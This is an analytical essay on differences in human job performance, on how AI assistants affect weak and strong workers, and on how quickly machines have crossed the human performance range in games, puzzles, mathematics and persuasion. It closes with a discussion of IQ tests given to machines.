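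Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, attributed the 2012 study's results to its measures. They listed seven conditions that a measure should meet before anyone uses it to infer how job performance is distributed, the first being that it should reflect what people do. Some of the 2012 study's measures were award nominations and votes, which depend heavily on other people's decisions, so an actor who is slightly better than a rival may get every nomination.

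O'Boyle and Aguinis had a fair reason for avoiding supervisors' ratings, the usual alternative. Companies often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve, so the ratings follow one even if performance doesn't. Because prizes exaggerate differences between people and ratings can hide them, neither shows reliably how uneven performance is in an ordinary job.

The review *How much does performance differ between people?* sensibly recommends asking how far the top 1 per cent are above the median, rather than whether a distribution is "heavy-tailed". It expects large gaps mainly in expert performance rather than in typical jobs. Fast-food work is clearly a typical job, but an executive's work is harder to classify because a company's results also depend on many other people's efforts.

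### Ability, practice and luck

People can differ in output because of cognitive ability, practice, effort or luck, and a count of sales or papers can't separate these. Luck in a single year tends to average out over a career, but cumulative advantage can make its effects last, as when a scientist with a few good papers gets the grants and assistants needed to write more. Several readers of the essay on Shockley preferred cumulative advantage to Shockley's hurdles as an explanation.

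Cumulative advantage can produce wide gaps between people of equal ability. Two equally good salespeople might start with one client each and gain new ones by recommendation, so that each one's chance of getting the next client is proportional to the number they already have. Once they have a hundred clients between them, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. About half the time, one will have at least three times as many clients as the other, and their manager will probably attribute the difference to talent.

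Psychologists estimate the contribution of cognitive ability by correlating test scores with later job performance. For years the standard figure was about 0.51, but in 2021 Sackett and several colleagues revised it to about 0.31, mostly by changing the correction for applicants who weren't hired. If a company hires only people with high scores, its employees' scores vary little and the test seems to predict little, so researchers raise the observed correlation to compensate. Sackett and his colleagues argued that earlier researchers had raised it too much, because in many studies hiring hadn't narrowed the range of scores as much as the correction assumed. After the revision, structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, predicted job performance better than cognitive tests.

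A correlation of 0.51 accounts for 26 per cent of the variance in performance, while 0.31 accounts for about 10 per cent. We can combine the newer figure with the SDs of output to get a rough idea of what a difference in test scores is worth:

expected difference in output = 0.31 × SD of output × difference in test scores (in SDs)

In Wolfram's British data, the average gap between kitchen staff and chief executives is at most about 21 IQ points, or 1.4 SDs. A gap of that size would predict a difference of 21 per cent of average output in a complex job and 8 per cent in a simple one. So if the average kitchen worker and the average executive had both trained for the same complex job, we would expect, from their test scores alone, a much smaller difference in performance than the fivefold gap between the top and bottom tenths of people who do such jobs.

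That estimate depends on several assumptions. Performance in the test studies usually means a supervisor's rating, which may not track output closely. Hunter and colleagues also had to correct for the people missing from their data, so their SDs could be off in the same way as the old correlation. The studies cover people who applied for a job and got it. Few kitchen workers apply to be engineers, and the figures leave out anyone who would have failed the training.

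### The same AI help for weak and strong workers

If a gap in output is mostly a matter of knowing what to do, giving everyone that knowledge should shrink it. AI assistants have made it possible to try this on a large scale, since an employer can give the same assistant to the best and worst workers at once. A simple way to describe the result is

share of the gap closed = 1 − (gap with help / gap without help)

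Suppose a weak customer-support agent solves two problems an hour and a strong one solves three. If an assistant raises the weak agent's rate to 2.6 and does nothing for the strong one, it closes 60 per cent of the gap.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that introduced such an assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during chats about technical problems. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI in product management, reports a sample of 5,179 agents and says that newer and less-skilled agents benefited most, while the assistant did little for the best and most experienced. *Experimenting with Generative AI* (2024) gives the average productivity gain in the study's 2023 version as 14 per cent.

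The less-skilled agents' messages also became more like those of skilled agents. This is the most direct evidence that part of the gap was knowledge, such as which questions to ask and how to phrase an answer. Skilled agents already knew these things, which would explain why they gained so little from being told.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, with agents who handle refunds, returns and late deliveries. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. The assistant operated only in the opening stage of a chat, and the agents could ignore it.

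The researchers divided the agents into fifths by their earlier customer ratings. Ratings rose most among the weaker agents, who also finished their chats sooner. Agents with unusually poor ratings would probably have improved a little anyway, but the comparison group included such agents too. Customers gave the top fifth lower ratings, were more often dissatisfied and more often came back with the same problem.

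Ni and colleagues doubt that the best agents trusted the AI assistant too much, because they used it less than others did and were more sceptical of it. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once. When top performers used the assistant, they spent more time away from each chat and replied more slowly late in the chat, so the assistant may have disrupted a routine that worked well.

The gap therefore narrowed both because the weaker agents improved and because the stronger ones got worse, and only the improvement can count as knowledge the assistant passed on. If the weak agent in the earlier example learns nothing and stays at two problems an hour while the strong one drops from three to 2.4, the formula still gives 60 per cent.

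It is also unclear how much the weaker agents learned about solving problems. Across all agents, the assistant improved speed and ratings but did not significantly change how often customers returned with the same problem within three days. It may have helped agents largely with speed and good manners, which customers value.

### Advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

The result was the opposite for running a business, which lacks customer support's large stock of recorded answers that worked. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, a random selection of whom received a business adviser based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The HBS AI Institute says a later version of the study followed more than 300 entrepreneurs, so the later results may come from a smaller group.

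The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the AI adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. If a strong business began with twice the revenue of a weak one, changes of that size would leave it with nearly 2.6 times as much.

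The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which advice they followed. The adviser might suggest cutting prices, buying advertisements and stocking a new product. Whether any of these is a good idea depends on the neighbourhood, the competition and how much cash the business has. The stronger entrepreneurs may have been better at judging this, and the adviser gave them more options to choose from.

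The same text made money for one owner and lost it for another, which counts against the idea that a machine with an executive's knowledge must be nearly an executive. This doesn't show that machines can't exercise judgement, because GPT-4 gave its advice without seeing the shop, and a stronger model with access to the accounts might have identified which suggestion the weaker owners should ignore. Running a small business in Kenya is also very different from running a large corporation, though it is closer to an executive's work than a support agent's job is.

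People may also differ in their skill at using AI. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a controlled study in education, calls this skill "AI interaction competence" and defines it as the ability to state what one wants, interpret the answer and refine it. People with more of this skill benefited more from the AI. Training and a framework for thinking about the task reduced the differences without lowering average performance, so at least some of this skill can be taught.

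### Novices in a biology laboratory

Laboratory work is a harder test of what written knowledge can do, because it also takes steady hands and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to teach themselves a set of tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of the time, which had done better than experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

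Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Results for the separate tasks were a little more favourable. With AI, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded in keeping a culture of human cells alive, compared with 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, but the plausible values ranged from 0.74 to 2.62.

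AI helped least where the models gave wrong information. Participants could get good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for joining pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. As a result, people with AI were no more likely to order the right things, though they placed their first orders sooner. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like when it goes well. The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones might make fewer factual mistakes.

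Nearly all the participants were novices, so the trial can't show whether AI brings a beginner closer to an experienced technician. It did include a test of nonverbal reasoning, which is close to what an IQ test measures. People with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells. With each step up the researchers' scale, the odds of success rose by a factor of 1.95 in the group without AI and 1.84 in the group with AI.

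The two figures are almost the same size, and when Hong and colleagues tested directly for a difference between them, they found no sign of one. The first figure is statistically significant and the second falls just short, but that doesn't show that AI made reasoning ability matter less. The researchers could run this test only on the cell-culture task, because too few people succeeded at the others. On that task, at least, AI seems to have helped strong and weak reasoners about equally, leaving the gap between them roughly unchanged.

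## How long machines took to pass from weak to best human performance

Machines have already overtaken people at some tasks, and we can use the dates to measure development distance directly, at least in years. A task's crossing time is the number of years between a machine matching a weak or beginning human and a machine surpassing the best one. If the fast-food argument is right, crossing times should be short. In Bostrom's version of the argument, they should be almost nothing compared with the years machines need to reach the bottom of the human range.

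### Five crossings

In 2020, AI Impacts published the times machines took to go from beginner level to surpassing the best people at several tasks. It also looked for the year of the first attempt at each task. Chess has the clearest scale. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at an Elo rating of 800 and the best human at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The first complete chess program, written around 1957, played at about 800. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list, when the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851, so the crossing took about 49 years. AI Impacts doesn't count Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov as the finish, because a weaker player can win a match.

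The Go scale runs from 30 kyu for a beginner to 9 dan for the top professionals. Early Go programs rarely played in tournaments, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses about their strength and concluded that they were better than beginners by 1987. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in 2017.

AI Impacts looked at which people the programs could beat at draughts and the video game StarCraft. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) starts from a program that its author, Arthur Samuel, demonstrated on television in 1956. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) starts from the game's release in 1998.

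The fifth task is to label photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images. The computer gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a picture belongs to. Few people do this for fun, so nobody knows what the best human could achieve. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people got between 74 and 89 per cent right, with a median of 81. The trained level is 94.9 per cent, the score of the better of two people who had practised on several hundred pictures.

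| Task | Weak end | Strong end | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner's rating, 1957 | Rated above every human, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Better than a beginner, by 1987 | Beat the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner or better, about 1956 | Drew six games with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 years |
| StarCraft | Could beat a new player, 1998 | Beat a leading professional, 2018 | About 20 years |
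| ImageNet labelling | Better than untrained people, 2012 | Better than a trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

The four games contradict Bostrom's view. Chess and StarCraft programs reached beginner level almost as soon as they could play, and draughts programs took less than ten years to do so. They then spent decades within the human range. Chess programs kept improving at a similar rate after they reached the top of that range. They gained an average of about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best program was rated 3558.

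Image labelling fits Bostrom's view much better, since programs took at least 14 years to match untrained people and only three more to match a trained one. This gives some support to the suggestion that people differ less at things their brains evolved to do, because recognising objects is an old ability that people share with other animals, while chess is a recent invention. But the gap between untrained and trained people was also unusually small here. The training consisted of looking at a few hundred pictures, which mostly teaches a person which categories exist and how to tell similar breeds of dog apart.

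### Moving the start and the finish

The three-year figure for ImageNet depends on treating the median of five people as the beginner. Using the worst of the five instead gives four years, because machines reached that level in about 2011. Using the best gives one year, because they reached that level in 2014.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts, sets the levels differently again. It defines a beginner as making about twice as many errors as the trained person, and a superhuman program as making half as many. By these definitions, programs went from beginner to superhuman between 2013 and 2017. The project counts the trained person as average, while AI Impacts put that person at the top of the human range, so a 2015 program that was superhuman by AI Impacts' definition was ordinary by this one.

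In chess, AI Impacts cites a rating of 1500 for the average player. A program that started there and improved at the average pace would have needed about 33 years to pass the best human, instead of 49 from the bottom of the human range. That is still a long time, because the average player is only a third of the way up the range. The online debate *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* includes the claim that the median practitioner of many mental tasks is likewise much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world.

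Some of the dates are also uncertain. AI Impacts calls its draughts data somewhat unreliable, and one piece of evidence that Samuel's program could play decently is that IBM's share price rose after shareholders saw it. The champion in the last draughts match, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because he had cancer, and the program never beat him. For StarCraft, the date of beginner level is based on private conversations with people who write such programs. The Swedish chess list rates programs largely on their games against each other, so its points may not be exactly equivalent to points in human ratings.

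The date when machines matched the best human players is even harder to determine for StarCraft. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a player who had placed about thirteenth in the 2018 championship standings. Many observers complained that it won by controlling its armies faster and more precisely than any human could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought they were mostly right. How good AlphaStar looks depends on whether its speed and precision count as fair advantages.

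Corrections of this kind could shorten the time from weak to best human performance by years, or by a decade or more in chess, but they can't reduce the 49 years to a few months.

A larger difficulty is that the time machines took to pass from beginner to champion at chess reflects differences in training as well as talent, since a beginner has hardly practised and a champion has practised for most of a lifetime. The fast-food worker and the executive also differ in experience, at least as much as in test scores. But a fast-food worker who has done the job for two years is not a beginner. A machine that matched this worker would already have crossed part of the range for that job, and yet it might not be on the range for running a company at all.

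### Mostly games

Four of the five tasks listed in AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* are games, and the fifth is diagnosing an eye disease. Researchers like games because they have fixed rules, opponents who are easy to find and a clear winner. These features also make old records easiest to find for games, whereas office work has no rating list going back to 1957.

Other evidence from the time also suggested gradual progress. In 2015, Grace wrote that backgammon had taken about two decades, and that machine translation and driving seemed to be moving gradually through the human range. The quick crossings she could think of were on easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates the first better-than-average program for limit hold'em, a form of poker, to 1997 and an unbeatable one to 2015. That is 18 years, but a program begun in 2007 had already beaten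 a team of six professionals, so the crossing took roughly a decade by that less demanding standard.

Grace gave two reasons why a more general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Progress at chess may have depended mostly on faster computers, while progress in general AI might depend on better algorithms or more data. Chess programs also gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of computing power. If computing power doubled every two years, 49 years of doubling would account for 735 to 1,470 of the roughly 2,100 points between beginner and champion, and better programming would have to account for the rest.

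Human brains may make much better use of extra size. Grace estimated very roughly that doubling a brain's size would add about 300 Elo points. She reasoned that a doubling is about seven SDs of brain size and that brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so a doubling would add about two SDs of intelligence. A machine that gained 300 points per doubling would need only seven doublings to cross the human chess range, or 14 years at the same pace. With the newer correlation of 0.24, it would need nearer 20 years. Grace called each step problematic, and the estimate extrapolates far beyond any measured brain size. It does show how crossing the same human range could take 14 years with one method and 49 with another.

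### Grid puzzles

Since then, language models have passed people at several tasks unrelated to board games. One is a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning program of 2020 solved 20 per cent of the puzzles. By early 2024 the best score was still only about 34 per cent, although developers had scaled up language models more than ten-thousandfold since 2020. In late 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model solved 76 per cent, and 88 per cent when it used an estimated $20,000 worth of computing per puzzle.

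There are human scores for both the middle and the top of this range. The first two people to try the hidden puzzles solved 97 and 98 per cent. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* cites a study of 1,729 people recruited online, who averaged 64 per cent on a public set. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5 per cent, matching the previous best. So machines went from above the average person to about the level of those first two testers in 19 months or less. (The sets of puzzles were not identical, and the public ones are somewhat easier.)

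ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, followed in 2025. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a typical puzzle takes a person several minutes, compared with about 30 seconds for the original. In May 2025 the best AI model solved 3.0 per cent, and Chollet and colleagues regard anything under 5 per cent as noise. The best score reached 84.6 per cent by February 2026 and passed 90 per cent by July. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives an average human score of 60 per cent, so the best machine score rose from near zero to well above the human average in nine months.

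That is not the whole human range, because nobody knows what the best person would score. At least two people solved each puzzle in the set, but not the same two each time. Some of the puzzles may be too hard for most people. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, there is about a 26 per cent chance that two or more will succeed, and the puzzle can then go into the set as "human-solvable". The volunteers were also not a representative sample of the public, and they worked in a 90-minute session with a $5 bonus for each puzzle they solved.

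ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static grids with small games without instructions. The best model scored 0.37 per cent when the test was released in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

These percentages are not shares of games solved. A machine's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes:

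score = (human actions / machine actions)²

A machine scores 1 per cent on a level if it takes ten times as many actions as the human to finish it. If it finishes every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human, it scores 63 per cent, about the same as GPT-6 Astra. It could also get a similar score by playing some games perfectly and failing at others. The formula originally compared machines with the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a later change to the median player, which raised scores only slightly.

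The way testers connect a model to the games matters much more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. OpenAI says the same model had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture. The model was in one sense far above nearly all humans, yet when the set-up discarded its earlier reasoning, it struggled with puzzles that ordinary people solve.

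### Mathematics

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of school competition problems, in 2021. The best model they tested solved about 7 per cent. They also gave a small sample of the problems to a few people. A computer science student who disliked mathematics solved about 40 per cent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved about 90 per cent. Google's Minerva reached 50 per cent in mid-2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95 per cent in September 2024. Machines therefore went from the student's level to the medallist's in a little over two years.

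The Olympiad itself is much harder. DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 on the 2024 problems, a point below the gold medal standard. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold, though a few of the teenage contestants got full marks.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, is harder still. The best score was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. In between, Epoch issued a corrected set of 43 problems for this tier after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The correction may have raised scores a little, because a right answer earns no credit when the answer key is wrong, but it can't explain most of the rise.

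Machines took longer than fourteen months to cross the full human range in mathematics, however. Most people would score zero on these problems, and few mathematicians could solve many outside their own specialities, so the set covers only a stretch near the very top of the range. Machines had been improving for years before they reached it. Even so, the speed of this last stretch is evidence against the idea that progress must become very slow close to the limits of human ability.

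### Persuasion

Persuading people is closer to an executive's work than solving grid puzzles is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people and AI models discussed political issues with members of the British public in typed conversations. The researchers measured how far each conversation shifted opinion on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

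Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best tenth from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. After eight hours of coaching with the AI model that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7. The AI models averaged about 13.9, and no individual human outperformed them. Their lead over the coached debaters was nearly as large as the coached debaters' lead over ordinary people.

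Hackenburg and colleagues trace most of the advantage to volume. The AI models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. AlphaStar raised the same problem, but a fundraiser or political campaign has no reason to slow its machine down, so the unrestricted result is the relevant measure of output. In a further test with real money, the AI raised an extra 21 pence out of a £1 bonus for charity, compared with under 7 pence for professional canvassers.

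Most of the change in opinion wore off. When the researchers asked the same people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This was still detectable, but the human persuaders' effect no longer was.

The study gives no start date, so it doesn't show exactly how long machines took to cross the human range. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early systems were no more persuasive than people on average and that others failed to match professional debaters. The human range in persuasion also looks narrow. Everyone from an average online volunteer to a coached world-class debater falls within about five points, so machines had a smaller gap to close than in chess.

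### Whether crossings have become shorter

In calendar time, recent cases look much faster than older ones. Chess took half a century, while competition mathematics took about two years to go from student level to medallist level. Part of this impression comes from how people choose which cases to count.

A list of completed crossings leaves out tasks that machines are still crossing, which can make recent crossings look faster than they are. Suppose that a third of all tasks take two years to cross, a third take ten and a third take forty, and that this never changes. In a list drawn up in 2026, the average would be 17 years for tasks that machines entered in 1960. It would be six years for tasks they entered in 2012, because the forty-year crossings would still be under way, and two years for tasks they entered in 2022. Crossings would appear to have become almost nine times as fast.

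Benchmark designers add a second distortion by leaving out tasks that models can already do, because they want a test that current models fail. The ARC-AGI-2 team found that the 2020 entrants had together solved 49 per cent of one ARC-AGI-1 set, mainly with programs that tried huge numbers of rules, so it avoided puzzles that could be solved that way. Scores on the new test therefore began near zero, although models were already fairly capable at such puzzles in general. A later rise from 3 to 90 per cent is partly a result of how the puzzles were chosen.

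The puzzles that are hard for AI systems also differ from those that are hard for people, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). A machine whose score rises from 60 to 90 per cent may therefore be solving more of the puzzles that most people found easy, rather than moving from an average person's ability to a gifted person's.

Once a test is public, developers can also train for it. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became known and could have prepared it with similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and Opus 5 did worse when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Scores on a famous test can therefore improve faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

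Even so, some of the acceleration is real. Nobody selected the Olympiad to be hard for machines, and its organisers write new problems every year, so developers can't train on the exact questions. ARC-AGI-1 kept the same kind of puzzle while machines passed the average human score and came close to the best. Machines now normally seem to take one to three years to cross the human range on problems that developers can write down and whose answers they can check. But the ImageNet crossing, from 2012 to 2015, was just as short, so the speed may depend as much on the kind of task as on the decade.

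Machines may now pass from weak to best human performance in less time because developers put in far more effort, even if the improvement required is just as large. A handful of people wrote the early chess programs, on computers far weaker than a modern phone, while today's largest AI companies spend many billions of dollars a year.

### Yudkowsky's concession and the replies

In 2025 someone posted on X that the biggest lesson of recent years was that Yudkowsky's chart, with its tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein, was completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He later confirmed he meant that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparently a village idiot to apparently an Einstein.

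He also defended himself, writing that the stretch in question was less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that machines had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with GPT-4o or o1. He added that when his peers had made a clear bet against him on this subject, he had won.

Several people thought he had conceded too much. One noted that language models could barely reason until late 2024 and that two of them reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad eight months later. If they reached Einstein's level within another couple of years, the chart would have proved largely accurate. Another would have called the rise nearly vertical even if it took ten more years. That is reasonable on the scale of evolution, or of computing since the 1950s. But Yudkowsky had once written about a rise to far beyond human level in weeks or hours, and a former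 colleague remembered his circle expecting it to take days, weeks or months. Even five years would be much longer than anyone who planned around a month had expected.

A second reply attributed the slow crossing to the training method. Language models learn by imitating human writing, and the internet contains a great deal of ordinary people's writing but very little of Einstein's. Imitation would then bring a model quickly to an ordinary level, after which each further improvement would need new research. On this view, the slow crossing reveals little about intelligence, and a different kind of AI might still cross the human range very quickly. A critic objected that measured progress, for instance in the length of tasks that models can complete, showed no sign of slowing after the easy gains from imitation. The two were partly talking about different things, since one meant a single training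 run, which takes a model from nothing to roughly human level in months, and the other meant the sequence of models over several years. Later mathematics results favour the critic, because models kept improving quickly well above the level of ordinary writing.

Others suggested that vast knowledge can stand in for intelligence. A model that has read a thousand textbooks may recognise the method a problem needs, where a cleverer person with less reading would have to invent it. Adding knowledge raises performance more slowly than adding intelligence would, so the model moves gradually through the human range. Their evidence was that a person improves far more than a machine from a thousand games of chess or Go. But developers have had little reason to make machines learn from fewer games, because a machine can play millions against itself for almost nothing. The explanation also works better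 for school problems, where the method is in a book, than for research problems nobody has solved before.

The last objection was that Yudkowsky's 2008 post was about the huge space above Einstein, not about speed, and that recent AI progress has no bearing on how large that space is. One of his critics promptly admitted to having read the post carelessly. The objection is right about the post's subject, but it is no defense of the prediction about time, which Yudkowsky accepted as his own and which step 4 of the fast-food argument depends on.

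Some participants doubted that the test had begun, because a model that is brilliant at some things and hopeless at others is not equivalent to a village idiot. That could be right, but this defense of the chart makes it useless for forecasting, because nobody can use it to predict when a machine will reach the upper dot without being able to tell when it has reached the lower one.

### What a forecaster can assume

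Step 4 is the claim that a machine able to do the fast-food worker's job is nearly able to do the executive's. This would follow if machines always crossed the human range quickly, but recorded crossings have taken 49 years, 18 years, three years and less than two. The quick crossings show that step 4 could turn out true for a particular skill. However, they are mostly for tasks with a written question and a checkable answer, and much of an executive's work is not like that. For example, it may take five years to learn whether a decision to enter a new market was right, so a developer can't train a machine by repeating that decision a million times and rewarding the good attempts.

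A job also combines many skills. Grace argued in 2015 that if machines move gradually through the human range at each skill, and do so at different times, their ability at the combination is unlikely to rise much faster. Suppose an executive needs three skills, and machines reach beginner level at them in 2020, 2023 and 2026, then take three, ten and twenty years to surpass the best humans. They would do so in 2023, 2033 and 2046. A company might accept less than the best at some skills, so machines could do the job sooner. But a forecaster would need a separate estimate for each skill, and couldn't get these from a single crossing time, such as that for chess or competition mathematics.

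## Human intelligence tests given to machines

Forecasting a separate crossing time for every skill in an executive's job would be very hard. It would be much easier if one number could place a machine on the human scale, as an IQ score does for a person. Step 4 of the fast-food argument, where a machine reaches the fast-food worker's level, depends on there being such a number. The obvious way to find it is to give the machine an IQ test, and programs have scored above 100 on some of these tests since 2003.

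### Why a short test works for people

An IQ test samples only a few skills, but psychologists use it to predict how people will do at many others. This works because abilities correlate in people. Suppose reasoning puzzles have a weight of 0.8 on the general factor and learning new names has a weight of 0.6. In Spearman's model, the two then correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If someone scores 130 on the puzzles, the best guess for their score on names is 100 + 0.48 × 30, or about 114.

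A human test-taker also has the abilities that test-makers leave out because nearly everybody has them. An employer who hires someone with an IQ of 95 doesn't check whether they can still remember the morning's instructions in the afternoon.

MIT Technology Review (2015) describes an IQ test as a set of questions plus a database of people's results. A machine can answer the questions, but the database contains only human results. It can show how many people would have got fewer answers right than the machine, but not what else a machine with that score can do. For example, among people who grew up hearing much the same words, those who learn faster tend to know more of them, so a vocabulary test is also a fair measure of how quickly they learn. A language model is trained on far more text than any person could read, so even a perfect vocabulary score isn't evidence that it learns quickly.

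Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, argue against using human IQ tests to measure machine intelligence. There is no standard population of machines, so "average machine" has no clear meaning, and a programmer can write a machine that fails the easy questions and gets the hard ones right. A tester also can't rely on the questions that are most informative about people. Completing a number series is closely related to *g* in humans, but simple programs could do it. Reading distorted letters has little to do with *g*, but machines at that time failed at it so reliably that websites used it to keep them out. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought it unclear whether machines had a general factor at all.

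### A student program of average intelligence

Dowe had helped to demonstrate the problem nine years earlier. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, gave twelve IQ tests to a program of about 960 lines. The program was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work. Its average score was 96, within the tests' normal range for people.

The program identified the kind of question by searching for keywords such as "number" and "sequence". For a number series it tried a few standard rules, such as adding a constant, multiplying by a constant, or adding the previous two numbers. For a question like "what completes the first word and starts the second?" it tried entries from a list of 25,143 words until one fitted. It had no method for six of the nine common kinds of question, including picture puzzles and finding the odd one out. Sanghi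 and Dowe gave it the score that random guessing would earn on those, so a picture question with four options counted as a quarter of a right answer. They also retyped most of the questions in a form the program could read, and a small change in wording could make it fail.

The program's average of 96 came from scores that ranged from 59 to 112.5. A person's scores would rarely vary that much between tests of the same thing. The program did well on tests that were mostly mathematics and logic, and badly on those that needed general knowledge or an understanding of language. Eight of the twelve tests came from the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and the program averaged about 106 on those. If his eight tests are counted as one, the overall average falls to 83.

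In 2011 Douglas Detterman, editor of the psychology journal *Intelligence*, offered to assemble a special set of IQ tests for IBM's Watson, which had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He doubted that anyone would accept the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that the student program had in effect already accepted it. They agreed that psychologists could find tests the program would fail. But they thought that choosing questions because machines fail them would produce a test for telling machines from people, and that it would need replacing every few years.

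They had hoped to do better with number and letter series whose difficulty was defined mathematically, roughly as the length of the shortest computer program that generates the series. People's scores on these series correlated strongly with their IQs. But the student program scored slightly better than people did, so defining difficulty exactly hadn't solved the problem either.

Scores continued to depend on the choice of test. Gizmag reported that a later program, built by Claes Strannegård's group in Gothenburg for non-verbal IQ questions, scored 150. In 2015, MIT Technology Review reported that an advanced system had matched the score of a four-year-old.

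### Language models and leaked questions

Unlike those programs, language models aren't built for IQ tests, so their high scores deserve to be taken more seriously. The journalist Maxim Lott has given many of them the online test of Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs, describing its picture puzzles in words. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on this test, but only about 116 on a second one whose questions had never been on the internet.

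Lott used the second test because the Norwegian questions are public, and a model's training data may include people discussing the answers. The drop of 20 points takes o3 from the top 1 per cent of people to the top 15 per cent. Leaked answers are the most likely explanation, but the two tests also contain different puzzles. Fewer people have usually taken a privately written test, which makes the conversion into IQ points less certain. The descriptions of the puzzles may also have helped o3. Sanghi and Dowe worried about this in 2003, because somebody who turns a picture into symbols for a program may already have done much of the work of solving the puzzle.

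The men who went on to run the largest Swedish companies also scored 116 on average, which is well above any plausible average for kitchen staff. But an IQ score doesn't give a machine a place on the human scale. In the spring of 2025, o3 couldn't run a company or work in a kitchen, even though its score was high enough for both, because it lacked abilities that nearly every human test-taker has.

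### Ten abilities instead of one

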